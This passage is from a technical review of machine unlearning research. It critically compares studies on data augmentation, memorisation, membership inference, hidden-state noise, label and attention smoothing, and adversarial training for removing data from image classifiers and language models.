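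Falcao and Cordeiro believe that augmentation helps by reducing memorisation, but they didn't measure it. Their figures allow a rough estimate. If the original model classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, the reference's error rate on a random forget set is roughly the average memorisation score. It will be a little too high, because the reference trained without thousands of images rather than just one. On CIFAR-100 at the 10% forget rate, this estimate fell only from 25.3% to 22.7%. That change seems too small to explain why SalUn's accuracy on the forget set rose by 28 points.

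A likelier explanation for SalUn and random relabelling is that augmentation interferes with the unlearning step. Both methods make the model memorise wrong labels for particular images, which is harder when every pass shows a different version of the image. On CIFAR-10, neither method had pushed accuracy on the forget set far below the reference without augmentation, so augmentation had little excess forgetting to prevent.

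Two more arms would test this, one with strong augmentation only in the original training and one with it only in the unlearning run. If augmenting only the unlearning run worked as well as augmenting both, developers wouldn't need to augment the original training data.

Falcao and Cordeiro also removed whole classes, with mixed results. TrivialAugment helped fine-tuning most. SalUn improved most on CIFAR-100 with AugMix. Random relabelling didn't improve, and some augmentations widened its gap. The mixed results make sense if augmentation helps by weakening the model's memorisation of individual images. A reference model trained without a class can't recognise it, so to match the reference, the unlearned model has to lose what the images in that class have in common, which weaker memorisation of each image doesn't remove.

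None of these tests used altered copies of the forget images. They show that augmentation can bring an unlearned model's results on the forget images closer to a retrained model's, but not whether unlearning also extends to similar images.

### Rewording facts before fine-tuning

The closest equivalent study on text does test neighbours. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri taught language models facts about invented people, using either one description per fact or three rewordings of it. They then removed some of the facts and measured what was left, using wordings the models had not seen during training or unlearning.

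Their main dataset, Eval-DU+, contains 862 facts about 100 people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". A reworded version might begin with "The father of Reid Perry". They removed 100 of these facts from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested one of the models on a version of TOFU, removing two authors.

They used two unlearning methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget text, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

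$$\theta_u = \theta_o - \alpha(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_o)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Each method ran on the exact training text, on one new wording per fact or on several new wordings, which makes six configurations.

Stronger unlearning removes more of the target facts but also damages others. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each configuration at a range of strengths and plotted how much of the other knowledge remained against how much of the target knowledge remained, each as a share of its starting level. Their score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, so the method isn't selective, and higher scores are better.

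Across all models and configurations, the score averaged 0.61 with single descriptions and 0.63 with three rewordings. The rewordings did better in 18 of the 24 pairs, worse in five and equally well in one. Wu and colleagues also report the score without adjusting for the starting level, and by that measure the rewordings did better in all 24 pairs. They say the rewordings did at least as well in 44 of the 48 comparisons across both versions, but their table shows 43.

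The unadjusted measure favours rewordings partly because models trained on them gave the right answers higher probabilities even before unlearning. On Eval-DU+, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 initially gave the right answer to an unseen wording an average probability of 0.68 after training on rewordings, against 0.47 after training on single descriptions. The adjusted gain is a fairer measure, and it is small, at about 0.03.

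Even this gain isn't clearly due to the original training. On Eval-DU+ it averaged 0.06 when unlearning used the exact training text, but only 0.01 when it used new wordings. For a model trained on rewordings, the exact text presumably included all three versions of each fact, so its unlearning run also used more varied text. On TOFU, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from runs that used new wordings. For models trained on single descriptions, unlearning with several new wordings instead of the exact text raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.63, so an operator who didn't reword the training data may lose little if they reword the unlearning text instead.

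#### Facts that share a paragraph

The arrangement of facts in the training text had a much larger effect than the number of rewordings. Wu and colleagues also trained models on three versions of a short biography of each person, each combining all the facts about that person. The table shows the published Eval-DU+ scores, averaged over the three models, for the four configurations that used new wordings in the unlearning run.

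| Training text | What the model had to forget | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | Scattered facts | 0.63 |
| Three rewordings per fact | Scattered facts | 0.64 |
| Flowing biographies | Scattered facts | 0.50 |
| Flowing biographies | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 |
| Biographies made of separate sentences | Scattered facts | 0.61 |

When the training biographies were written as flowing prose, unlearning a person's family details destroyed other knowledge as fast as it removed those details. Forgetting everything about a person was easier because the forget set then matched whole training texts. Splitting the biographies into one sentence per fact prevented most of the loss of other knowledge, even though each training text still covered the whole person.

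Real documents usually look more like the flowing biographies. Wu and colleagues suggest identifying likely targets in advance and rewriting the text to separate them from the rest. They acknowledge that a developer who knew the targets could leave them out, but answer that when training starts, nobody knows which public figures will later want their family details removed.

These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who found that rewordings in the training data made a target harder to remove. The results differ because Xu and colleagues left the rewordings in the training data at deletion time, as material the model could keep. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the fact in every wording, and no retain loss protected any version of it.

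A developer who stores generated rewordings or synthetic images has to record which original each one came from, so that both can go in the forget set. Random crops made during training don't need this record, because no more are made once the source image is removed.

### Whether memorised samples are harder or easier to forget

If memorisation makes unlearning harder, reducing it in advance is sensible. Zhao and colleagues found that it usually does. They sorted the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images by memorisation score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, from the least memorised, the most memorised and those with scores near 0.5. They judged each unlearned model by a single number:

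$$\text{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_f)(1 - \Delta_r)(1 - \Delta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set, the retain set and the held-out test data. ToW, short for "tug-of-war", equals 1 when all three accuracies match.

Most methods scored lower as memorisation rose. On the least memorised images, even the original model, with no unlearning, did well. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also treats highly memorised samples as harder to unlearn, because removing them may take more steps and so do more damage to performance on the rest.

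Chang and Khanna (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, although Khanna also co-wrote *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*. They argue that the more a model memorises, the more easily it forgets.

Their argument is about whether unlearning can move a model away from the solution it reached in training. They consider an update that lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Near the trained solution, the effect depends on how steeply each loss curves. Leaving out the randomness of small training batches, which their full analysis includes, a displacement $w$ in one direction changes by

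$$w_{k+1} = \big[1 - \eta(1-\alpha)h_r + \eta\alpha h_f\big]\,w_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting, and $h_r$ and $h_f$ are the curvatures of the retain loss and the forget loss in that direction.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1. If both losses curve in the same direction, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.96. After 100 steps less than 2% of it remains, because the retain set has pulled the model almost back to where it started. If only the forget loss curves in that direction, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.03, and after 100 steps it is 19 times as large.

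Chang and Khanna use the term "coherence" for how closely samples align. Coherence is high when a model has learned a pattern that many samples share, because their losses curve in similar directions, and unlearning is then hard. If the model has instead memorised the random quirks of each sample, the directions are nearly perpendicular and unlearning is easy.

They present this link as a theorem about a two-layer network trained on a mixture of shared signal and random noise. The theorem is weaker than their summary of it. It gives upper bounds on two quantities, and they use the ratio of these bounds as a guide to coherence, but a ratio of upper bounds doesn't bound the actual ratio. The result for strong signal also exceeds the one for strong noise by a factor of at most 2, and both leave constants unspecified that could outweigh this difference.

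Their experiments give more direct support. In the small network, the forget loss rose most in the settings that produced memorisation. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images and tried to make it forget a tenth of them. They expected more noise to cause more memorisation. The table shows the forget-set loss and its standard deviation.

| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
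|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.56 ± 0.56 | 1.49 ± 0.98 |
| 400 | 1.44 ± 1.56 | 2.39 ± 1.28 | 5.51 ± 1.87 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The model with the most noise forgot fastest, but the difference between the other two was well within the variation. The argument also depends on each image keeping the same noise throughout training, so that the model can memorise it. Adding fresh noise on every pass would be data augmentation and should have the opposite effect.

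#### Speed and distance

The two groups mean different things by "easy". Chang and Khanna measured how fast the forget loss rises and had no retrained reference, while Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model ended up from the reference. A memorised sample can be easy in the first sense and hard in the second. For example, the reference doesn't predict the wrong label of a mislabelled photograph, so unlearning has to change the model a lot, even if each step makes a large change. The reference still classifies an ordinary photograph correctly, so unlearning should barely change the model's answer, and it doesn't matter that the answer is hard to change.

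A fast rise in loss can even be a warning sign. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. By step 450, all three of Chang and Khanna's models had passed that level on average, which means they gave the correct class a lower probability than an even guess would. The reference probably wouldn't do that on typical CIFAR-10 images.

SalUn and random relabelling were the exceptions in Zhao and colleagues' tests, as both did better on highly memorised forget sets. This fits the same account, because both methods sharply lower accuracy on the forget set, which is right only when the reference model also fails there. Reducing memorisation should therefore, if anything, make them perform worse. Their improvement on CIFAR-100 in Falcao and Cordeiro's study is further evidence that something other than lower memorisation helped.

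Chang and Khanna's explanation requires memorised samples to be geometrically separate from the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal features, but all their forget sets, including the most memorised one, overlapped heavily with the retain set. This conflicts with Chang and Khanna's explanation but doesn't refute it, because Zhao and colleagues measured separation by internal features, while Chang and Khanna used the curvature of the loss. Nobody has yet measured both in the same model.

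There is little evidence from language models. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* found that unlearning harder examples gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and performance. It also found that unlearning made the model memorise similar training samples less, but had no significant effect on similar text outside the training data. If the side effects of unlearning fall mainly on memorised samples, augmentation could protect the retain set by reducing how much of it the model memorises.

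An operator who can't change the original training can use these findings by choosing an unlearning method for each sample based on how strongly the model memorised it. Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 images from each memorisation level into one forget set on CIFAR-10. They left the least memorised images alone, fine-tuned to remove the middle group and used SalUn on the most memorised. This scored 0.965 on ToW, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning and 0.731 for SalUn when each was applied to the whole set at once. Splitting the set at random and unlearning the parts in turn didn't help. Memorisation scores take a lot of computation, but a less demanding estimate based on the model's confidence worked about as well.

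### Membership inference on augmented models

Some researchers warn that augmentation weakens privacy. Pan, Andrews and colleagues (2024) write in *Privacy-Preserving Debiasing using Data Augmentation and Machine Unlearning* that membership inference attacks had a 20% better success rate on models trained with augmentation. They cite *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), but that paper doesn't report the figure.

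Yu and colleagues' results depend on the attack. The ordinary attack measures the model's loss on the original image and treats a low loss as a sign that the image was in the training data. Yu and colleagues' attack uses all the losses from several altered copies of the image, because the model trained on such copies. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Ordinary attack, no augmentation | Ordinary attack, augmentation | Strongest new attack, no augmentation | Strongest new attack, augmentation |
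|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 91.3 |
| ResNet110 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 65.6 | 67.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 62.9 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 70.1 |

Augmentation made the ordinary attack less successful and the new one more successful, by 1.5 to 7.6 points. The wide ResNet leaked more information about its training data even though its test accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.2%, so better generalisation didn't guarantee better privacy.

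Other studies are more favourable to augmentation. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) reports lower attack success on augmented models, but its attack used only the original sample. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) provides stronger evidence because it tested an attack with ten altered copies on six datasets and still found that augmented models leaked less overall than unaugmented ones.

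The number of altered copies per image may explain part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues made a limited set of copies of each image, usually ten, and their attacks became less successful as that number grew. A model that sees the same ten copies throughout training can memorise all ten. Image classifiers are commonly trained with random augmentation that makes a new version on every pass, which gives the model less to memorise.

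An attack that tests only the original image could therefore miss what a model trained with augmentation still reveals about altered copies of that image. Falcao and Cordeiro report no attack that combines several copies, so their membership scores may understate how much information remains after unlearning. Running such an attack on both the unlearned model and the retrained reference would show whether the extra leakage comes from the deleted samples.

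## Adding random noise and smoothing inside the model

Somebody has to write and check each rewording in a forget set, and each one covers only one more phrasing. Adding random noise to a model's hidden states creates a slightly different version of the same sample on every pass, with almost no extra work. Xu and colleagues added such noise to forget samples to extend forgetting to similar inputs. Three other techniques are called noise or smoothing but have different aims.

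| Technique | What it changes | On which samples | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold smoothing | Hidden states, with random noise | Forget samples | Extend forgetting to similar inputs |
| Random Noise Augmentation | The targets of the retain loss, with random noise | Retain samples | Protect harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set |
| Label smoothing | The labels | Forget samples | Spread the model's answer over the other classes |
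| Attention smoothing | How sharply the model focuses on particular words | Forget samples | Remove facts but keep the writing fluent |

### Noise on the forget samples

Xu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the output of one layer $l$ while the model processes a forget sample:

$$\tilde{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \gamma\,\xi^{(l)}, \qquad \xi^{(l)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state and $\gamma$ controls the amount of noise. The full loss has three terms:

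$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{target}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{reworded}} + \alpha_3 L_{KL}$$

The first is a forget loss on the target sample, the second is the average of the same forget loss over its rewordings, and both use the noisy hidden states. The third keeps the model's next-token probabilities on retained data close to those of the original model. In the paper, the forget loss on a text with tokens $x^1, \dots, x^T$ is

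$$L_{\text{target}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta^{\text{noisy}}(x^t \mid x^{<t})$$

The minus sign is wrong for gradient ascent, the method Xu and colleagues describe at this point. For a single token, this loss is 0.11 when the model gives the forgotten token a probability of 90% and 4.6 when it gives 1%, so minimising it would teach the model the sample again. Implementing gradient ascent from the formula requires removing the minus sign from both forget terms. The third term has to stay as it is, because flipping its sign too would drive the model away from its old behaviour on retained data.

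In their experiments, Xu and colleagues combined their additions with other base methods. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they used NPO and training on random answers. On the 3-billion-parameter version, they used only random answers, with and without a retain loss. The printed sign is correct for random answers, provided that the random answer replaces the stored one.

Noise alone worked poorly. The result depended heavily on $\gamma$, a suitable value was hard to find, and forgetting stayed incomplete within the available number of passes. Xu and colleagues then added rewordings of the target and used less noise, with $\gamma = 0.618$ for the smaller model and 0.318 for the larger one. This brought the ROUGE score on questions similar to the target close to its level before the model was trained on the dataset. The base methods and noise alone both left clearly higher scores. Adding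 noise and rewordings changed general performance, including on the CommonsenseQA test, only marginally, but no test covered retained neighbours.

These values of $\gamma$ are hard to reuse because the paper doesn't give $\sigma$, the layer or the number of rewordings. The same $\gamma$ adds ten times as much noise if $\sigma$ is ten times as large.

#### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues tested the base methods, noise alone, and noise with rewordings. They didn't test rewordings alone, so their results don't show whether the noise contributed anything to the combination. There are several reasons to suspect that the rewordings caused most of the combination's effect.

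A rewording in the forget set trains the model on an input much like the test questions. A language model had generated the test questions by rephrasing the same targets, and the paper doesn't mention any step to prevent overlap between the two groups of rewordings. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore have come from training on nearly identical questions. Wang and colleagues had also found that unlearning a reworded text removed the original wording without added noise.

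The rewordings also changed the balance of the loss. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$, the forget terms together have twice the weight of a single forget loss, while the weight of the retain term is unchanged. An experiment to isolate the effect of the noise should keep the total weight on forgetting constant, for example by setting $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$.

The noise-only run may not have been a fair test of noise. The text gives $\gamma = 0.618$ for the smaller model "in both cases", which could mean both base methods or the runs with and without rewordings. If the noise-only run also used that value, its noise level was the one chosen for combining noise with rewordings, which was supposed to need less noise.

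#### Why noise can weaken gradient ascent

Noise may have a different effect on forgetting than on ordinary training. For a small amount of noise, the average prediction loss $\ell$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h + \gamma\xi)\big] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the total curvature of the loss around the hidden state. Dang and colleagues use the same approximation to argue that pushing hidden states in random directions raises the loss on forget samples.

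Ordinary training with noise minimises this average, which favours low curvature and so keeps the loss low around the clean hidden state. Gradient ascent maximises the average, and can do so by increasing the curvature. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the loss on the clean state is 0.1 and the noise has variance 0.25. Raising the curvature from 0 to 16 increases the average loss to 2.1 but leaves the loss on the clean state at 0.1. The model then fails on the noisy states used during unlearning but still gives the old answer in normal use, when there is no noise.

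This could explain part of the incomplete forgetting that Xu and colleagues saw, since NPO also works by making the stored answer less likely. It wouldn't explain a failure with random answers, because unlearning with those minimises a prediction loss, so the noise should spread the new behaviour as it does in ordinary training. An operator trying noise on forget samples should probably start with a base method that has a fixed target.

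### Whether random noise reaches real neighbours

Noise helps only if it moves a hidden state towards the hidden states of similar real inputs, such as rewordings of the same text. Researchers often assume that realistic data lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, most random grids of pixels don't look like photographs. The hidden states of real sentences may lie near such a surface too. If so, noise that pushes a state away from the surface trains the model on states that no sentence produces.

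Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026), in *AutoAnchor*, worked out how much of a random direction leaves the surface. Their subject is unlearning in models that generate images from text. They split each change $\Delta$ into a part along the manifold and a part $\Delta_N$ at right angles to it. If the space has $d$ dimensions, the manifold has $k$, and $\Delta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, then for any margin $t$ between 0 and 1,

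$$\Pr\left(\frac{\|\Delta_N\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} > 1 - \frac{k}{d} - t\right) \ge 1 - e^{-dt^2/8}$$

If a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and real sentences vary in only 20 directions around it, then on average 99% of the squared length of random noise lies off the manifold. With $t = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that this share exceeds 89% in at least 92% of cases.

Wen and colleagues have to assume that the updates made by existing image-unlearning methods behave like random directions. This is debatable, because each update comes from the difference between two of the model's own predictions. Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the result applies more directly to the noise in Xu and colleagues' method than to the updates it was written for. Neither group tested whether the hidden states of a language model lie near a surface with so few dimensions.

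If they do, $\gamma$ would be hard to set, because in 2,048 dimensions random noise is about 45 times as long as its typical component in any one direction. Noise large enough to move a hidden state as far in the direction of a particular rewording as the rewording itself would must also move it much further in directions that mean nothing, and the model may no longer process the sentence properly. Smaller noise hardly moves the state towards the rewording at all.

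Noise could still be useful. The curvature term sums contributions from all directions, so if the model's response changes mainly along the few meaningful ones, these will dominate the sum. Later layers may also suppress the meaningless part of the noise. An experiment could test this by measuring the differences between the hidden states of several rewordings and adding noise only along those differences. Adversarial training, which searches for the worst change within a set size, is another way to find directions that random noise would mostly miss.

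Rewordings don't have this problem, because the hidden states they produce come from real sentences. This is another reason to expect the rewordings to matter more than the noise in the combined method.

#### Smoothing around a sample and moving it

Smoothing controls how far a change extends around a forget sample, while other methods choose what the sample should be mapped to. AutoAnchor, for example, searches for an anchor, a substitute concept that the model should draw when someone asks for the forgotten one. The anchor must be related to the forgotten concept without being a synonym, since replacing "nude" with "naked" would make the model forget nothing. It should also be reachable along the manifold. Computing reachability directly is impractical, so Wen and colleagues compare the model's cross-attention maps, which show where in an image the model places each concept.

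They report that adding their anchors to existing methods improved concept removal by 6.30% and the handling of other concepts by 6.65% on average, measured by how well the images matched their text prompts. These results support choosing a realistic destination, but don't show whether random noise helps. ManiF-SMC (2026) is also one of the methods that move forget samples across the manifold.

*Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) uses "manifold" in yet another sense, for the set of weight settings that leave the model's outputs on the retain set almost unchanged. Its method tries to keep unlearning updates within this set to protect retained behaviour, and adds no noise to hidden states.

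### Noise on the retained samples

Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) is meant to protect harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. Dang and colleagues compare the errors on such questions to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants training samples that make a model misbehave whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Unlearning can create such triggers by accident. With RMU, for example, the model learns to link individual words in the forget text to the method's random target vector, so a word such as "SARS-CoV-2" triggers the same response in a question about something else.

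To test this, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each question of the general-knowledge exam MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2". They ran nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, with and without RNA. The table shows accuracy for five of them, first without RNA, then with it. KL and MSE both measure how much the model's outputs on retained data have changed, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the stored answer.

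| Method | Hazardous-knowledge questions | MMLU | MMLU with the forget word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| NPO with KL | 27.2 → 27.7 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 29.4 → 48.0 |
| NPO with MSE | 26.2 → 28.8 | 56.2 → 56.7 | 43.2 → 46.3 |
| DPO with MSE | 25.9 → 29.2 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 24.9 → 56.0 |

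The damage barely appears in ordinary MMLU scores. DPO with MSE lost about five points on the ordinary exam and 35 on the altered one. RNA improved the altered score for all nine methods. Dang and colleagues calculate that it recovered an average of 66% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its two variants, and 52% for the six preference-based methods. Scores on eight other benchmarks usually changed by less than a point, although a few fell by two or more.

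RNA also slightly weakened forgetting in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the hazardous-knowledge questions. This could explain part of its benefit, because a model that forgets less also reacts less to forget words. The extreme case was NPO with MSE and dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It scored 58.7 on the altered exam, better than RNA, but it had barely unlearned anything, scoring 51.9 on the hazardous questions. RNA weakened forgetting much less, so this effect is unlikely to account for most of its benefit. Comparing versions tuned to the same level of forgetting would remove the doubt.

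#### How the noise works

RNA puts the noise on the hidden states of the frozen original model, which serve as the target for retained questions. For RMU, with the noise $\delta$ added at the layer where the retain loss compares the two models, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|z_\theta - (z_{\theta_o} + \delta)\|^2 = \|z_\theta - z_{\theta_o}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights of the model being trained, so the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes individual updates more random. RNA therefore doesn't smooth an RMU model's response around retained samples the way noise on the model's own hidden states would. With preference-based methods, the noise passes through the original model's later layers before it reaches the target. The unlearned model then learns to match an average over noisy outputs, which smooths the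 target. Dang and colleagues explain the benefit differently, arguing that the noise blurs the boundary around forget words and makes them less effective triggers.

They also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance that a forget word causes in the hidden state and $\nu$ the variance of the added noise. Let $g$ and $g^{\text{per}}$ be the gradients of the loss without and with the forget word. The probability that the RNA model fully rejects the word's harmful effect is then approximately

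$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g^{\text{per}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

If the two variances are equal and the two gradients are equal, this comes to 35%. It can never exceed 50%, because as the noise grows, the change in loss becomes unrelated to the forget word and is as likely to be negative as positive. The paper nevertheless describes the result as holding "with high probability". The theorem also assumes that the finished model's hidden states carry the noise, but training adds it only to the targets. The measured accuracies are therefore much better evidence for RNA than the theorem. They also show that accuracy on the altered questions rose with more noise at first and then fell.

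A drawback of RNA is that it can make relearning faster. When Dang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 forget samples, the RNA models recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than the others. They suggest that a smoother loss makes learning easier, including relearning the forgotten material. Smoothing over the weights, by contrast, is meant to make relearning harder.

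An operator could add noise to both the forget samples and the retain targets. Neither group tried this, and the two might work against each other, because noise on forget samples should make more inputs trigger the new behaviour, while noise on retain targets (RNA) should stop stray forget words from triggering it. The combination would need separate tests on reworded forget questions and on harmless questions that share their vocabulary.

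### Smoothing labels

Label smoothing is a standard way to make classifiers less overconfident. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\alpha$, it changes the label of the correct class from 1 to $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and the label of every other class from 0 to $\alpha/K$. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, combined gradient ascent with a negative smoothing rate. With $\alpha = -0.1$ the labels become 1.09 and −0.01. Gradient ascent then reverses the signs, so that unlearning an image with the correct label $y$ means minimising

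$$-1.09\,\ell(y) + 0.01\sum_{y' \ne y}\ell(y')$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the prediction loss for class $y$. The first part makes the correct class less likely, and the second trains the model towards all the other classes equally. This should counteract squeezing, in which most of the displaced probability goes to the leading alternative. It doesn't stop the loss from falling without limit, because the first part still has no floor. Di and colleagues balance it with ordinary training on the retain set.

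The smoothing rate for each forget sample depends on how many retain samples lie close to it, on the grounds that a sample in a crowded area needs less forgetting. This is a sensible way to account for retained neighbours. However, the published algorithm produces rates of zero or more, while the theory requires negative ones. An implementer therefore has to check the sign here too.

The main test on CIFAR-100 removed a random tenth of the training images. The table gives percentages for UGradSL+, the version that is slower because it goes through the whole retain set.

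| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 70.5 | 100.0 | 70.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 97.4 | 97.5 | 76.1 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.5 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 18.8 |
| UGradSL+, tuned for maximum forgetting | 36.1 | 92.3 | 61.1 | 17.4 |
| UGradSL+, tuned to match retraining | 78.3 | 99.9 | 73.6 | 3.8 |

Depending on its settings, the same method either overshot badly or came close to the retrained reference. When set to forget as much as possible, it had almost eight points lower retained accuracy and nine points lower held-out test accuracy than retraining. On CIFAR-10, the better of the two UGradSL versions had a gap of 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for random relabelling, so label smoothing gave almost no advantage there.

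One experiment comes closer to testing retained neighbours. Di and colleagues trained a model to sort the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups and removed one of the five kinds within a group, such as one kind of fish. A model retrained without those images still put 86.7% of them in the right group, presumably because it had learned from the other four kinds. UGradSL, the faster version, reached 77.1% when tuned to match retraining, and its held-out test accuracy was 75.8%, against 81.2% for the retrained model. Some of that loss may have fallen on the other four kinds in the group, but the paper gives only overall accuracy. It also lists an average gap of 2.40 for UGradSL+ in this test, although the separate scores imply about 32.

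*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adapts the idea to language models, which have no short list of classes to spread the probability over. In its method, Smoothed Gradient Ascent, other models write normal text for each forget sample. The model being unlearned learns this text while it unlearns the original, and a smoothing rate sets the balance between the two. The paper reports better results than plain gradient ascent on TOFU, a Harry Potter benchmark and a news benchmark, with less damage to general performance. This fits the general pattern that unlearning works better when the model has something definite to learn in place of the forgotten answer.

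### Smoothing attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, obtain such a target from the original model itself. A language model uses attention to decide how much each earlier word should influence the next one. For every earlier word it computes a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Attention smoothing divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first:

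$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V; \tau) = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ produce the scores, $V$ holds the information to pass on, and $d_k$ is a fixed size. The model behaves normally at $\tau = 1$, and a higher temperature makes the weights more even. For example, three words with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get weights of 87%, 12% and 2% at $\tau = 1$, but 51%, 31% and 19% at $\tau = 4$.

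The procedure has three steps:

1. Make a frozen copy of the original model and raise the temperature in all its attention layers. This copy is the teacher.
2. Run the forget samples through the teacher and record its next-token probabilities.
3. Train the model, at its normal temperature, to reproduce those probabilities on the forget set, with a retain loss on the retain set.

This removes facts more than grammar because recalling a fact depends more on attending to the right words. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o divide the answers in TOFU into factual words and function words such as "is" and "the". As the temperature rose, the teacher's loss increased much more steeply on the factual words than on the function words. If the temperature is too high, the teacher produces gibberish and the model learns to do the same, so the operator has to choose a temperature for each task.

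The table shows results on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Forgetting combines five measures on the forget set, including how unlikely the stored answer has become and how varied the output is. Utility combines similar measures on the retain set, real authors and world facts. Both run from 0 to 100, with higher being better. Gradient ascent, NPO, maximum entropy and attention smoothing use ordinary training on the retain set here. The "I don't know" row shows the best of three versions.

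| Method | Utility, 1% of authors removed | Forgetting, 1% | Utility, 10% removed | Forgetting, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 75.8 | 3.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 64.1 | 71.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| "I don't know" answers | 75.7 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 46.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 76.8 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

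Attention smoothing forgot more than the other methods in the table, and utility fell by only two points when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. NPO forgot nearly as much in that test but lost 19 points of utility. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean, so a single measure near zero, such as the variety of the output, pulls the whole score to zero. Gradient ascent's zero therefore doesn't mean that the model remembered everything.

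The comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the forget data, so it isn't clear what forgetting score an operator should aim for. The score also covers only the original forget questions. Attention smoothing evens out the influence of words within a question but doesn't directly make the model treat different questions alike, so tests on reworded questions are needed to show whether the forgetting extends to them.

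The teacher could also supply targets for such reworded questions, so nobody would have to write suitable answers, because its higher temperature affects every input. Training one version on the original questions and another on the originals plus rewordings, with the same number of updates, would show how much the rewordings add. An operator would need to keep questions about retained neighbours out of this step, since the teacher loses facts about them too.

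## Training against worst-case changes to inputs and hidden states

Adversarial training searches for the few harmful changes that random noise would mostly miss. Ordinarily, these are changes that make a classifier wrong, and the classifier then trains to label the changed images correctly. In unlearning, the harmful change is one that makes the model right again. Each update has two steps:

1. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches near each forget sample for the change $\delta$ that best restores the forgotten behaviour.
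2. The outer step keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights until the behaviour disappears there too, while the retain loss protects the retain set.

With $v$ as the input or the hidden state, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell_f(v+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r$$

The operator has to keep the radius $\rho$ small enough to exclude retained neighbours.

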